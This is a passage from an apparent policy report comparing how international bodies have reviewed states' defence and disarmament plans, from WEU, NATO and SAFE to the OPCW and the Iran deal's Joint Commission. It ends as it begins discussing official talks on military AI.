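For decades this problem was largely theoretical, because the only countries with nuclear submarines already had nuclear weapons or, like India, were outside the treaty. Canada considered buying some in the late 1980s but dropped the idea. In 2021 Australia announced it would acquire nuclear-powered submarines with American and British help, under the AUKUS partnership. Their reactors will use highly enriched uranium, which can also be used in bombs. Australia opened formal talks with the IAEA on a paragraph 14 arrangement in 2023. Brazil, which is developing its own submarine and fuel, is negotiating under a similar clause in its safeguards agreement.

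By late 2025 neither country had concluded an arrangement, and no state had ever brought one into force. Australia and its partners say that the reactors will arrive as sealed units and that the Agency will be able to confirm that no material has gone missing. China objects that the clause was never meant to cover a transfer of weapons-grade uranium from nuclear-armed states. Both negotiations concern how the Agency can account for the fuel when inspectors may not freely examine a submarine. The two governments still decide how many submarines to have, how to arm them and what missions to give them.

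## Reviews of defence plans in the Western European Union, NATO and the European Union

In 1954, West Germany accepted a limit of 350 tons on the submarines it built at home and agreed that only the council of Western European Union (WEU), its alliance with six other states, could relax the limit. The IAEA, by contrast, has no say in the size of Australia's submarines. Allies have reviewed one another's defence plans since 1954, mostly in NATO and recently also in the European Union. WEU set ceilings on forces and weapons, NATO sets targets, and the EU's SAFE scheme attaches conditions to loans.

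| | WEU | NATO | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a state submits | Yearly figures on weapons, production and budgets | Details of its forces, plans and spending | A plan for the purchases the loan will pay for |
| Who decides | The WEU Council, by a majority that varied with the subject | All allies except the one receiving the targets | EU governments, by qualified majority |
| Cost of refusing | No fixed penalty | Criticism from allies | No loan |

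### Ceilings for a rearming Germany

In the early 1950s the United States wanted West German troops to help defend Europe against the Soviet Union, but France feared a new German army. The first proposed solution was a European Defence Community with a common army, but the French parliament rejected the plan in August 1954. Two months later Britain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg agreed to admit West Germany and Italy to their existing alliance and added protocols on arms control to its treaty. The amended treaty, the Western European Union's *Modified Brussels Treaty* (1954), came into force in May 1955.

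The second protocol capped the land and air forces that each member placed under NATO's supreme commander on the European mainland in peacetime. Five members kept the maximums they had negotiated for the failed Defence Community. Britain's limit was four divisions and a tactical air force, and Luxembourg's was one regimental combat team. Although the governments had chosen these limits themselves, a country needed the unanimous approval of the WEU members before it could accept a NATO recommendation to exceed its limit.

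Britain also accepted a minimum force level, promising to keep its four divisions and air force, or their equivalent, on the mainland and not to withdraw them against the wishes of a majority of members. In principle, its allies could therefore block a British defence cut, although Britain could disregard the promise in "an acute overseas emergency". In 1957 Britain decided to pull forces back and rely more on nuclear weapons. According to CVCE's *Armaments control*, a history from a research centre on European integration, the French then worried less about limiting Germany than about keeping British forces on the mainland.

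The third protocol, reproduced in German History in Documents and Images' *Protocol Modifying and Completing the Brussels Treaty* (1954), recorded West Germany's promise not to make atomic, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. West Germany could still help make them elsewhere. In January 1957 the French and German defence ministers secretly agreed to cooperate on military programmes, including atomic ones. Italy joined a three-way agreement that November, and WEU learned of it only afterwards.

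A second German list covered long-range and guided missiles, certain naval mines, strategic bombers, warships over 3,000 tons and the larger submarines. The WEU Council had to approve any change to this list by a two-thirds majority, after Germany had requested it and NATO's supreme commander had recommended it on military grounds. According to Hansard (1980), the record of British parliamentary debates, WEU amended the paragraph on warships five times between 1958 and 1973 and cancelled it in July 1980. Germany got the changes it requested, but for 25 years it had to seek its neighbours' approval before going ahead with its larger naval projects.

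### How the Agency checked

The protocols also created an Agency for the Control of Armaments, with about twenty experts in Paris. Each year it sent members a questionnaire about their weapons, production, arms trade and defence budgets. It compared the answers with information from NATO and with American and Canadian records of military aid, then sent small teams to inspect in person.

The WEU Council's report for 1962, in the Assembly of Western European Union's *Proceedings, Ninth Ordinary Session, First Part* (1963), describes 65 inspections made that year with three weeks' notice. Inspectors visited depots, military units and factories, and counted missiles by the serial numbers on their bodies. They found no forbidden production at seven German shipyards, aircraft works and chemical plants.

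The inspections were quite thorough, but the standard they applied was weak. WEU had not yet drawn up its tables of maximum levels for forces under national command, so the Agency accepted any quantity that did not exceed what the state itself had reported. For forces under NATO command, it consulted NATO and again found the reported quantities appropriate. The Agency could therefore fault a government for misreporting its weapons, but was unlikely to find that it had too many.

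The Western European Union's Agency for the Control of Armaments had limited access. Members had signed a convention in 1957 giving it a legal right to inspect, but not all of them had ratified it by 1962, so inspectors could enter a factory only if the firm and the government agreed. Britain had negotiated an exemption for everything on its soil. In 1970 the Agency found that France had not declared Mirage aircraft that had been built for Israel but were still in France because of a French arms embargo.

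CVCE credits the Agency with helping to restore trust between France and Germany, which was its main purpose. It is hard to say how much the ceilings contributed, because Germany rearmed slowly and took until the end of 1963 to form its planned twelve divisions. In the Western European Union's *Document on institutional reform of WEU* (1984), ministers called the controls mostly "superfluous" and decided to end those on conventional weapons by January 1986, but kept those on atomic, biological and chemical weapons.

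### The vote on French nuclear weapons that never took place

Article 3 of the third protocol went much further than the rest. Once members that had kept the right to produce atomic, biological or chemical weapons had passed the experimental stage and begun "effective production" on the European mainland, the Council was to decide by majority vote the level of stocks they could hold there. For nuclear weapons this applied to France, since Britain made its bombs at home. France's allies could in principle have outvoted it on the size of its arsenal. The Quebec Agreement, by contrast, had given Britain a say in the use of American bombs but not in their number.

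The article did not name anyone to decide when effective production had begun. In November 1959, three months before France tested its first bomb, a British minister told Parliament that French weapons had not reached that stage, so there was "no question of reference" to WEU (Hansard 1959).

In February 1961 the French ambassador in London, Jean Chauvel, told the Council that circumstances had changed since 1954. According to archive summaries published by CVCE, France argued that the United States now kept nuclear weapons on the continent that WEU could not control, so any ceiling would bind France alone. Britain answered that the Council's authority would begin when production began, and that no one could accuse the Council of failing in its task because it had not yet used that authority.

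A year later Edward Heath, then a Foreign Office minister, told Parliament that the treaty's conditions had "not yet been fulfilled" and that the Council had accepted French assurances on this point (Hansard, 1962). William Warbey, a Labour MP, asked how long it would be before Germany evaded its obligations too.

French officials doubted that the argument would last. In October 1962 Chauvel's successor, Geoffroy de Courcel, warned Paris that the other members were becoming reluctant. He proposed justifying the delay of Article 3 on the new ground that the article discriminated against France. This suggests that France did not intend to accept a ceiling even after production had begun.

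The Agency lacked the expertise to contradict France. It had asked several times for a nuclear expert, but in 1959 the French government called the appointment unnecessary and premature. Hansard shows that the Agency still had none in 1962. Yet in March 1963 Heath reported that it had found all members' statements for 1962 satisfactory. In the same exchange, Warbey pressed the point about French stocks without much success (Hansard, 1963).

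When French nuclear bombers entered service in 1964, France could no longer plausibly claim to be experimenting, but it still refused controls. In 1967 de Courcel promised the Agency full cooperation in inspecting French installations, except where atomic weapons were concerned. A British official had already listed the refusal among seven French "sins" against WEU. France later declared the units that operated its Pluton short-range nuclear missile, and the Council approved their numbers each year, but neither the declarations nor the approvals covered the warheads. By 1979 France was also resisting inspection of the units.

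The other six members could have set a ceiling by majority vote without France's consent. They probably held back because a ceiling would have been of little use when they had to rely on France for the facts about its weapons and could not make it give any up. France had also left NATO's military command in 1966, and its allies had reason to avoid another quarrel. Britain was poorly placed to defend the rule because it argued that its own nuclear stores on the continent belonged to NATO and were closed to the Agency.

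### The "Three Wise Men" of 1951

NATO's members had too few forces. By September 1951 the generals were asking for more than governments had offered, and finance ministers were struggling with inflation and the cost of imports after the outbreak of the Korean War. The allies set up a Temporary Council Committee to find out whether the generals were asking for too much or the governments were offering too little.

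The twelve-member committee left the detailed work to Averell Harriman of the United States, Edwin Plowden of Britain and Jean Monnet of France, who had helped allocate Allied shipping in 1918. People called them the "Three Wise Men". Ismay's *NATO the first five years 1949-1954* says that they sent every government a questionnaire on its troops, training, equipment and arms production for the next three years, and on what its economy could afford. The plan of work in the US State Department's *The United States Delegation on the Temporary Council Committee* (1951) suggested giving governments about two weeks to describe their difficulties.

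A screening committee under an American general then went through each country's military plans with its senior officers and recommended changes, mainly to cut extras and concentrate money where it would produce the most fighting strength. The three men then questioned ministers from each government about defence and economic policy. Their staff worked for NATO as a whole rather than for their own countries. Ismay, who was NATO's first secretary general and proud of the exercise, writes that governments parted with "some of their most jealously guarded secrets". In 1942, by contrast, the American chiefs would not give a combined board their order of battle.

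The Temporary Council Committee reported on 18 December 1951, and governments sent back comments. The US State Department's *Supplementary Report of the Temporary Council Committee* compares the extra defence spending the committee suggested to European members with the amounts they accepted.

| Year | Suggested increase ($ million) | Accepted ($ million) | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1951/52 | 576 | 223 | 39% |
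| 1952/53 | 817 | 469 | 57% |
| 1953/54 | 1,033 | 529 | 51% |

Governments thus accepted about half of the money. They found the military advice easier to accept, and some had already begun to lengthen national service, train more reservists or reorganise their programmes. The committee had no power to amend anything, but it had some leverage through American military aid, on which the European build-up depended. This leverage was imperfect because the United States, while fighting in Korea, could not guarantee that the equipment would arrive on time.

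In February 1952 ministers met in Lisbon and adopted the committee's goals, which were firm for 1952 and provisional for the next two years. They agreed to have about 50 divisions and 4,000 aircraft by the end of 1952. The supplementary report had warned that about a quarter of the divisions would be ready only if governments solved a range of problems, most of them financial.

NATO cut its larger goals for later years, which had once reached 97 divisions, and so appeared to have met them. Time magazine reported, as NATO planned for 1954, that the alliance's land forces were some 30% below the earlier goal. Money was one reason for the cuts. Planners had also come to think that a smaller land force, with German divisions added, could slow a surprise attack, and that aircraft were now the more urgent need. Either way, the targets moved towards what governments were prepared to provide, as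 the Supreme War Council's demands for a general reserve had done in March 1918.

The procedure outlasted the goals. The committee had recommended repeating the exercise regularly, and Ismay describes the Annual Review as its direct continuation. By the end of the decade the review was routine. A resolution in the US State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation at the North Atlantic Council Ministerial Meeting* (1958) describes the review as a critical examination of each country's forces and of the improvements the country could include in its next programme.

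### NATO's planning process today

The modern version, the NATO Defence Planning Process, runs in a four-year cycle. As NATO describes it publicly, it has five steps:

1. Governments agree political guidance on the number, size and type of operations the alliance must be able to carry out.
2. NATO's two strategic commands work out the forces and equipment this would require.
3. Planners divide the total among the allies and give each a package of targets.
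4. Governments carry out the targets, alone or together, with help from NATO staff.
5. NATO surveys each ally's plans and progress, usually every two years, and the other allies discuss the results.

In the third step, planners are supposed to share the burden fairly and set each country a demanding but reasonable challenge. The country can argue that its package is too large or unsuitable. All the allies then examine the package together under consensus minus one. Finally, defence ministers approve the full set.

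Consensus minus one, under which an ally cannot veto its own package of capability targets, is a stronger rule than the Temporary Council Committee had. It probably improves the bargaining position of NATO's planners, because a government that cannot veto its package has a reason to negotiate early. But the rule only determines what NATO asks for. The ally's government and parliament still decide whether to raise a brigade or buy an air-defence battery, so the rule does not let NATO amend a national programme. Because the packages are classified, outsiders can seldom tell whether an ally objected to its own.

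A NATO ally that misses a target gets a critical assessment, which the other allies read and discuss. The ally does not pay a fine or lose its vote. The United States, as the strongest member, can put pressure on allies, but it does so outside the planning process, through threats about trade or its commitment to defend Europe.

At their summit in The Hague in June 2025, the NATO allies committed to spending 5% of GDP a year on defence and related items by 2035. At least 3.5% is for core defence and NATO's capability targets, and up to 1.5% is for related items such as infrastructure and resilience. Each ally has to submit annual plans showing a credible path to the goal, and NATO is to review progress in 2029.

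Before the summit, Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, wrote to NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, that the 5% goal was unreasonable. Rutte replied that Spain would have flexibility in how it met its capability targets. Spain then joined the declaration but said it could meet those targets by spending 2.1% of GDP. Rutte said he was convinced it would need to spend 3.5%. The public cannot judge who is right because the targets are secret. Donald Trump threatened to make Spain pay twice as much through trade.

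Spain could have blocked the pledge, because a summit declaration needs every ally's agreement, but it could not have vetoed its own capability targets, which NATO sets by consensus minus one. Spain accepted those targets but not NATO's estimate of what they would cost.

NATO estimated in August 2025 that every ally with armed forces would spend at least 2% of GDP on defence that year, meeting the older guideline. Spain was almost exactly at 2%, and only Poland, Lithuania and Latvia were above 3.5%. Three allies met the guideline in 2014, when leaders adopted it. The reviews probably don't explain most of the increase, since spending rose most steeply after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and amid growing doubts about American protection.

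### SAFE: loans with conditions

The EU's scheme gives governments a more direct reason to comply. Under Security Action for Europe (SAFE), a regulation the Council of the EU adopted in May 2025, the EU borrows up to €150 billion and lends it to member states for defence purchases. The loans last up to 45 years, and borrowers repay no principal for the first ten. These terms mainly attract governments that would pay higher interest if they borrowed alone, and Germany did not apply.

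A government that wants a loan submits a defence investment plan describing what it intends to buy and how the purchases meet the rules. The European Commission assesses the plan and proposes a decision. The Council, made up of national ministers, then approves the loan by qualified majority, so the applicant cannot approve its own loan or block a decision alone.

The regulation limits the Commission to checking whether a purchase qualifies for the money. Purchases must fall into listed categories, and at least two countries must normally buy together, although the rules allowed single-country purchases for the first year. Components from outside the EU, Ukraine and a few associated European countries may make up no more than 35% of the cost. The Commission does not decide whether a country has too many tanks or needs a different army, and a government can still buy an ineligible weapon with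 its own funds.

Nineteen of the 27 member states applied, and in September 2025 the Commission provisionally divided the full €150 billion among them. Poland was allocated the largest share, about €43.7 billion, slightly less than it had requested. Governments submitted their plans by the end of November. In January 2026 the Commission endorsed sixteen plans in two groups, and by mid-February the Council had approved the loans. The plans of Czechia, France and Hungary had not yet reached that stage.

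The announcements for those sixteen countries listed approvals and amounts, but no case in which the Commission had rejected a plan or made a government remove a weapon from one. This is fairly weak evidence that the review changed nothing, because officials can settle objections privately before a formal decision. The conditions may also have had their main effect earlier, when governments chose joint purchases and European suppliers to qualify for the loans. For a government that would have made the same purchases anyway, the loans only made borrowing cheaper.

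### Whether the reviews reach military AI

WEU's control of armaments ended long before military AI became important, but its record shows how quickly a fixed list of weapons can go out of date. The Council's report for 1962 noted that lasers might become destructive weapons by the end of the decade. The protocols did not mention lasers, because the technology emerged after 1954. The Agency could follow developments, but adding a weapon to the list of controlled armaments required a unanimous decision. The definitions of Germany's forbidden weapons also excluded equipment used for civilian purposes or research, an exemption that would cover most of the work behind a frontier AI model.

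NATO's public account of the targets that ministers approved in June 2025 emphasises air and missile defence, long-range weapons, logistics and large land formations. The classified packages may well include AI for command or intelligence, but public documents do not show whether they do. NATO has had an AI strategy since 2021, with principles such as lawfulness and reliability, but the published steps of the planning process do not include testing national AI systems against these principles.

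NATO is also encouraging its members to use more AI. In 2025 it bought a version of Maven for its operational command, and the allies adopted a plan at The Hague to bring new technology into service within 24 months. A slow AI programme will tend to count as a shortfall in a review that sets minimum capabilities.

The SAFE regulation lists artificial intelligence, together with electronic warfare, among the products that its loans can pay for. For this group of products, the contractor must be able to change the design without restrictions from a country outside the scheme. A government that wanted a loan for an American targeting system might therefore have to renegotiate the contract or find another supplier. The rule protects European control over the technology. The Commission does not use it to judge whether a system is safe or how much authority the system should have over targets.

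## Approval of disarmament plans: chemical weapons and Iran's nuclear programme

A government that dislikes the conditions of a SAFE loan can buy the same weapon with its own money. Two other bodies have had more power over states, because parts of a state's plan could not go ahead without their approval. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, judges how its members get rid of chemical weapons and the plants that made them. The Joint Commission of the 2015 nuclear deal judged parts of Iran's nuclear programme.

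The OPCW's rules bind all its members, including the United States and Russia, but those countries had agreed to abolish chemical weapons before anyone examined their plans. The Joint Commission had more say over what a state could build in future, but only Iran had to submit its plans, and it did so in return for sanctions relief.

### What the chemical weapons states submit

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in April 1997. Under its Verification Annex, published by the OPCW, a state with chemical weapons must declare the coordinates of each storage site and provide a site diagram and an inventory of chemicals and munitions. It must also submit a general plan for destroying the weapons, covering the quantities for each year, the plants to be used, safety standards, cost and likely obstacles. The state must then submit a detailed plan for each year at least 60 days before that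 year's work begins. Few governments have ever disclosed a weapons programme in such detail, and those that did were closing the programme down.

The Convention itself sets the deadlines for destruction. A founding member had to destroy 1% of its most dangerous weapons within three years, 20% within five, 45% within seven and all of them within ten. The state chooses the method, but it may not dump the weapons in water, bury them or burn them in open pits.

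Three parts of the OPCW deal with these plans. The Technical Secretariat employs the inspectors, the Executive Council has 41 member states, and the Conference includes every member. Their powers depend on the kind of plan.

| Plan | Who judges it | If they disagree with the state |
|---|---|---|
| General plan for destroying weapons | The Council checks it against the treaty's timetable | The Council consults the state to bring the plan into line |
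| Inspection of a destruction plant | The Secretariat drafts the plan and the Council reviews it for approval | Consultations, then the Conference |
| Destroying a former weapons factory | The Council and the state must agree on the plan | Consultations, then the Conference, while undisputed work continues |
| Converting a former weapons factory to peaceful use | The Conference, on the Council's recommendation | Up to 90 days of consultations, then a decision |
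| Extending the final deadline | The Conference, on the Council's recommendation | The original deadline stands |

The Council has little more than a right to review the general plan. It can tell a state that its schedule is too slow, but the annex gives it no power to write a faster one. Its power to approve inspection plans is more substantial, but those plans cover how inspectors will monitor the work rather than how the state does it. If any Council member objects to an inspection plan, it does not take effect automatically, and the Council has to consult the state.

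A single state cannot block a decision about its own plan. The Council normally needs a two-thirds majority on matters of substance, according to the OPCW's *Executive Council*, though in practice it has generally worked by consensus. Fourteen of the 41 members could therefore stop a decision by withholding their votes. The Conference also seeks consensus first and, if that fails, decides by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting.

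### Converting a weapons factory

The OPCW's strongest power is over factories that a state wants to keep. By default, a state must physically destroy a chemical weapons factory, including its equipment and buildings. A state that wants to use the site to make something else, such as fertiliser, must ask the OPCW for permission under the rules in its *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and Its Verification*.

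In its request, the state must justify the conversion and list the chemicals the plant will make, the equipment it will use and the buildings that will be altered. The state must also explain how these changes will prevent the plant from returning to weapons work. Inspectors visit within 90 days to check the request, and the OPCW's director-general recommends conditions. The Conference then decides whether to approve the conversion and on what terms. Work cannot begin until the state and the OPCW have signed an agreement on how the plant will operate and how inspectors will check it.

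Some conditions are fixed. The state must destroy all the specialised weapons equipment, and the converted plant may not handle any chemical on the Convention's two strictest lists. If a factory was already doing civilian work without the required precautions, the Council can order the state to shut it down, remove equipment and modify buildings. For ten years after conversion, inspectors may enter the plant at any time. They also have managed access to the surrounding site, under rules that let the state hide unrelated secrets.

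This is a full power to amend, since the Conference can forbid a government to use its own factory or set the terms on which it does. The Conference has also used it often. According to NACWC, India's national authority for the Convention, 14 states declared 97 production facilities, of which they destroyed 74 and converted 23. Seven of the converted plants were still under OPCW monitoring. The totals do not show how many requests governments changed or dropped during the process.

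The power probably worked because refusal was the default, so a state that could not agree with the other members lost the factory. The Conference did not have to compel anyone to do anything new, and the owner had a commercial reason to give inspectors what they wanted.

### The deadlines that Russia and the United States missed

Destroying the weapons themselves was harder, and it took longer and cost more than governments had expected, mainly because of the need to protect workers, nearby residents and the environment. In December 2006 the Conference gave Russia and the United States until 29 April 2012 to finish, the latest date the Convention allows. By 2011 it was clear that both would miss that deadline.

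| | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Declared stock | About 40,000 tons | About 28,000 tons |
| Share of most dangerous weapons destroyed by end of 2011 | 60% | 90% |
| Completion date set in 2012 | December 2015 | September 2023 |
| Actual completion | September 2017 | July 2023 |

The declared stocks come from the footnotes to *The OPCW's Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2014), a legal article. The shares destroyed come from the OPCW's annual figures. Libya was also late, after a breakdown at its disposal plant and then a civil war.

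If a member breaks the Convention's rules, the Conference can suspend that member's rights, recommend that other states take collective measures, or bring a grave case to the UN Security Council. But Russia and the United States could each veto any action there, and according to the legal article, the OPCW's Executive Council did not regard the penalties as a viable option.

The Conference instead adopted the OPCW's *Final Extended Deadline of 29 April 2012* (2011) by 101 votes to 1. If the three countries missed the deadline, each would submit a new plan with its own completion date. They would also report at every regular Council session, attend a yearly review and invite Council delegations to see the work. The new plans were only to be "considered and noted" by the Council, which would not vote to approve them. The decision also recorded that any delay would be unrelated to the three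 countries' commitment to the treaty.

Iran cast the only vote against. It wanted the Conference to declare the three states in breach, report them to the United Nations and set a short time limit. Its legal point was sound, since the Convention rules out any extension beyond 15 years, although Iran also had its own quarrel with the United States. The article's subtitle calls the result an "informal noncompliance procedure", but this understates how far the two largest possessors were allowed to set their own timetables.

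The arrangement was still sensible. Both countries were destroying their weapons, and money was more useful for building incinerators than suspending their voting rights would have been. A reviewing body's strongest members usually withhold something from a state that falls behind, but here they paid to help it catch up. In 2002 the G8 governments promised to raise up to $20 billion over ten years for work that included destroying Russia's chemical weapons.

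The United States destroyed its last declared chemical munition, in Kentucky, on 7 July 2023. The OPCW (2023) announced that it had verified the destruction of 72,304.34 metric tonnes of chemical weapons since 1997. This is the best record of any body that has supervised the disarmament of great powers. It is weaker evidence that such a body can change those powers' plans, because Russia and the United States had chosen the goal, the methods and, in the end, the dates.

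The total also covers only what governments declared. In March 2018, less than six months after Russia finished destroying its declared stock, someone used a nerve agent against a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied responsibility.

### Syria's undeclared weapons

The OPCW had more control over Syria than over Russia or the United States. Under a separate rule for states that join the Convention more than ten years after it came into force, the Executive Council decides the order in which they destroy their weapons and how inspectors will check. Syria joined in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States was threatening air strikes, and Russia helped negotiate disarmament as the alternative.

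The Council set the terms in decisions of 27 September and 15 November 2013, which are still in force according to the OPCW (2025). Syria had until the middle of 2014 to eliminate its weapons, which gave it a tenth of the time that founding members had. Because of the civil war, other governments shipped the most dangerous chemicals abroad and destroyed them there. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the last of those due for removal left the country in June 2014.

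The Council also disputed Syria's plan for twelve former production sites, seven in hardened aircraft hangars and five underground. Syria offered to weld the doors shut and put obstacles inside. The American delegate, Robert Mikulak, objected that workers could reverse this within days, while the Convention requires physical destruction. In July 2014 the Council and Syria agreed that Syria would raze the hangars and permanently seal the underground sites. Syria got a concession on the tunnels but had to do far more than it had proposed. This is one of the clearest cases in arms control of an international body changing a government's detailed plan.

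The body could not change plans for weapons it did not know about, and Syria had not declared its whole programme. The OPCW later found that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks on one village in 2017. In April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. No member had received this penalty before. The suspension seems to have had little effect on Bashar al-Assad's government, which Russia still protected in the Security Council.

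After rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, the new authorities let inspectors visit sites that the old government had kept hidden despite the penalty. In October 2025 the UK Government's *Statement to the 110th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* described evidence of a highly toxic nerve agent at an undeclared site. In May 2026 inspectors reported a significant quantity of undeclared weapons, equipment and documents, according to UNN's *Syria has begun destroying the remnants of Assad-era chemical arsenal*. The Council restored Syria's rights by consensus in July, DW reported.

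In August 2026 inspectors watched Syria destroy 42 empty aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions whose destruction there they had verified since 2014 (UN account in The Times of Israel's *Syria has started destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials, UN envoy says*). Syria's UN envoy said that Israeli attacks had at times halted the work, according to News' *Syria announces 1st chemical materials destruction since fall of Assad regime* (2026). Russia still disputes the findings against Assad's government, and its ambassador expressed "reasonable doubts" about them, according to The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026).

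### The Joint Commission and Iran

In the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, the nuclear deal of July 2015, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and closer inspection by the IAEA. In return, other governments lifted sanctions on its oil, banks and trade. The Joint Commission supervised the deal. Its eight members were Iran, the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union.

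Iran had negotiated the main limits, which were in the agreement itself. For 15 years it could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, far below the roughly 90% used in bombs, and could keep no more than 300 kilograms of this enriched uranium. The Commission decided matters that the agreement left open. Iran needed its approval for the final design of a reactor at Arak, for moving certain advanced centrifuges to the prototype stage, for large hot cells (shielded chambers for handling radioactive material), and for exports of enrichment equipment.

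Most Joint Commission decisions required consensus. Iran's projects could not start without approval, so any one of the other seven members could stop a new hot cell by refusing to agree. On the Supreme War Council, unanimity had instead protected the country whose plan was under review, so the effect of a voting rule depends heavily on what happens if there is no decision.

None of the Commission's other seven members had to submit anything about its own programme, although five had nuclear weapons. Iran accepted this unequal arrangement because sanctions had cut its oil exports roughly in half. Iran also benefited from the Commission, because it could complain there if the others were slow to lift sanctions.

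### The redesign of the Arak reactor

Iran had been building a 40-megawatt heavy-water reactor at Arak, which it said was for research and making medical isotopes. A reactor of this type produces plutonium as it runs. The original design could have produced enough for one or two bombs a year, though Iran would also have needed a plant to extract it.

The agreement let Iran continue the project with a smaller reactor. It included a conceptual design for one limited to 20 megawatts and running on low-enriched uranium, which would produce much less plutonium and none of weapons grade in normal operation. Iran would own and manage the project, and an international group would help with the design and check it. The Commission had to approve the final reactor design before construction, and it also had to approve the fuel design.

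Iran had to disable the old reactor before it got sanctions relief. In January 2016 it removed the core vessel and filled its channels with concrete, and the IAEA confirmed this. The next steps went slowly. China and the United States led the international group until 2018, when the United States left the deal and Britain took its place. Iran never finished the new reactor, and Israel bombed the site in June 2025.

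The Arak case comes close to outside control of a national programme, since foreign governments changed the size, fuel and purpose of a major project already well under way. But Iran had accepted the most important changes in negotiations. The Commission could then hold Iran to them during the detailed engineering, when a state can quietly recover much of what it has conceded. Detailed drawings can take years to produce, and a body that approves only the outline may miss what is added in them.

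### Approving purchases and settling disputes over access

The Commission also reviewed sales to Iran of nuclear equipment and of civilian goods that also had nuclear uses. A company that wanted to make such a sale needed its own government to apply to the UN Security Council. The application described the goods, their intended use and the buyer. The Council passed it to a working group of the Commission, which had at most about six weeks to make a recommendation by consensus. The recommendation took effect unless the Council voted to reject it.

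The procurement channel gave outsiders a view of Iran's programme that did not depend on Iran's own declarations. If inspectors found controlled foreign equipment that no one had approved, the purchase itself would be a breach. The channel handled only a few dozen applications in its first three years and approved most of them. Some suppliers stayed away because they feared American sanctions or found the procedure slow, so the low number of applications did not prove that Iran was buying little.

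The most unusual voting rule concerned access to undeclared sites. If the IAEA suspected secret nuclear work at one, it had to give Iran its reasons and ask for an explanation. If the answer did not satisfy the agency, it could ask to visit. They then had 14 days to agree on access or another way to resolve the question. If they failed, the Commission had seven days to advise on what Iran must do, either by consensus or by at least five votes from its eight members. Iran then had three days to comply, for a total of 24 days.

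The United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union together had exactly the five votes needed to settle a dispute over the objections of Iran, Russia and China. The rule was stronger than consensus minus one because it removed the vetoes of Iran's two most powerful supporters as well as Iran's own. The agreement said that requests must not aim to interfere with Iranian military activities unrelated to the deal.

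Critics in 2015 argued that 24 days would let Iran remove the evidence. Supporters replied that traces of uranium are very hard to clean up. That is true, but the argument is weaker for computer work or tests that use no nuclear material. Neither side's prediction was tested. There is no public record of the members ever using the five-vote rule, and the American withdrawal left the remaining Western members one vote short of the five needed.

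### Withdrawal and the return of sanctions

On 8 May 2018 President Trump took the United States out of the agreement and began to restore American sanctions. The IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Trump objected to the deal itself, which he thought would expire too soon and was too narrow because it did not cover missiles or Iran's allies in the region.

The Commission kept meeting, but it had lost its leverage, as any body that relies on a reward does when the country controlling the reward withdraws it. Most large European companies left Iran to avoid losing the American market, so the remaining members could not deliver the promised trade. Iran waited a year, then began to exceed the limits one by one. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%.

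The negotiators also gave the agreement a means of enforcement that got around the veto in the Security Council. If a participant complained of serious non-compliance, the old UN sanctions would return unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to keep the sanctions relief in place. A permanent member could therefore bring sanctions back by vetoing that resolution, but no member could use its veto to protect Iran. This arrangement left the veto in place, whereas Baruch had wanted in 1946 to abolish it for atomic violations.

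Britain, France and Germany started this process on 28 August 2025, two months after Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear sites. A resolution to continue sanctions relief got only four of the Council's 15 votes on 19 September, and the sanctions returned on 28 September. Iran, Russia and China called the move legally void. As the mechanism's designers had intended, Russia and China could not stop it. But the mechanism could only punish Iran, which by then had already endured years of American sanctions and a bombing campaign.

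The return of sanctions did not bring inspectors back to the bombed sites. Before the strikes Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*, and the IAEA does not know what has happened to it. A second war began on 28 February 2026. In September the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* that the only inspections in the quarter before the board's November meeting were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

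The United States, Britain, France and Germany told the meeting that Iran could let inspectors in at once. The day before, Iran, Russia and China had said in a joint statement that full inspections could resume only after the hostilities ended and Iran had credible guarantees against further attack (summarised in Israel National News, *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*).

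## Official talks on military AI up to December 2026

No government has given an outside body the kind of authority over its military AI that the Joint Commission had over Iran's nuclear projects. Since 2023 governments have endorsed principles, voted for resolutions and agreed to keep talking. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Almost all of these steps fall below the lowest rung of the ladder of powers, the receipt of information, because they do not oblige a state to tell anyone about its programme. A few come close to that rung, but the state decides what to share.

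### The review that states do themselves

The only review of new weapons that the law of war requires is one that each state conducts itself. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, applies when a state studies, develops, buys or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare". The state must determine whether international law would prohibit using the weapon or method in some or all circumstances. About 175 states, including Russia and China, have joined the Protocol. The United States has not ratified it, but has reviewed the legality of its weapons under its own rules since the 1970s.

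Such a review can change a programme, since a ministry's lawyers may demand changes to a weapon or refuse to clear it. Outsiders rarely hear when this happens. The Protocol does not oblige a state to publish its findings, list the weapons it has examined or follow any particular procedure, and only a minority of members have publicly described a regular procedure. The lawyers also consider only whether a weapon is lawful, so the review does not limit how many lawful weapons a state builds.

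AI makes legal reviews of weapons harder. An artillery shell keeps the same properties between legal approval and use, but a targeting model may behave differently after an update or in a place its developers never tested, so the state has to decide which changes call for a new review. It is also unclear whether decision support software counts as a means or method of warfare. A government that decides it does not could review a missile without reviewing the software that proposed its target.

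### Voluntary principles and UN forums

In 2023 the Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits called REAIM, short for Responsible AI in the Military Domain. At the first summit, the United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. None of the resulting texts is legally binding.

| Text | Endorsed by | Major powers outside it |
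|---|---|---|
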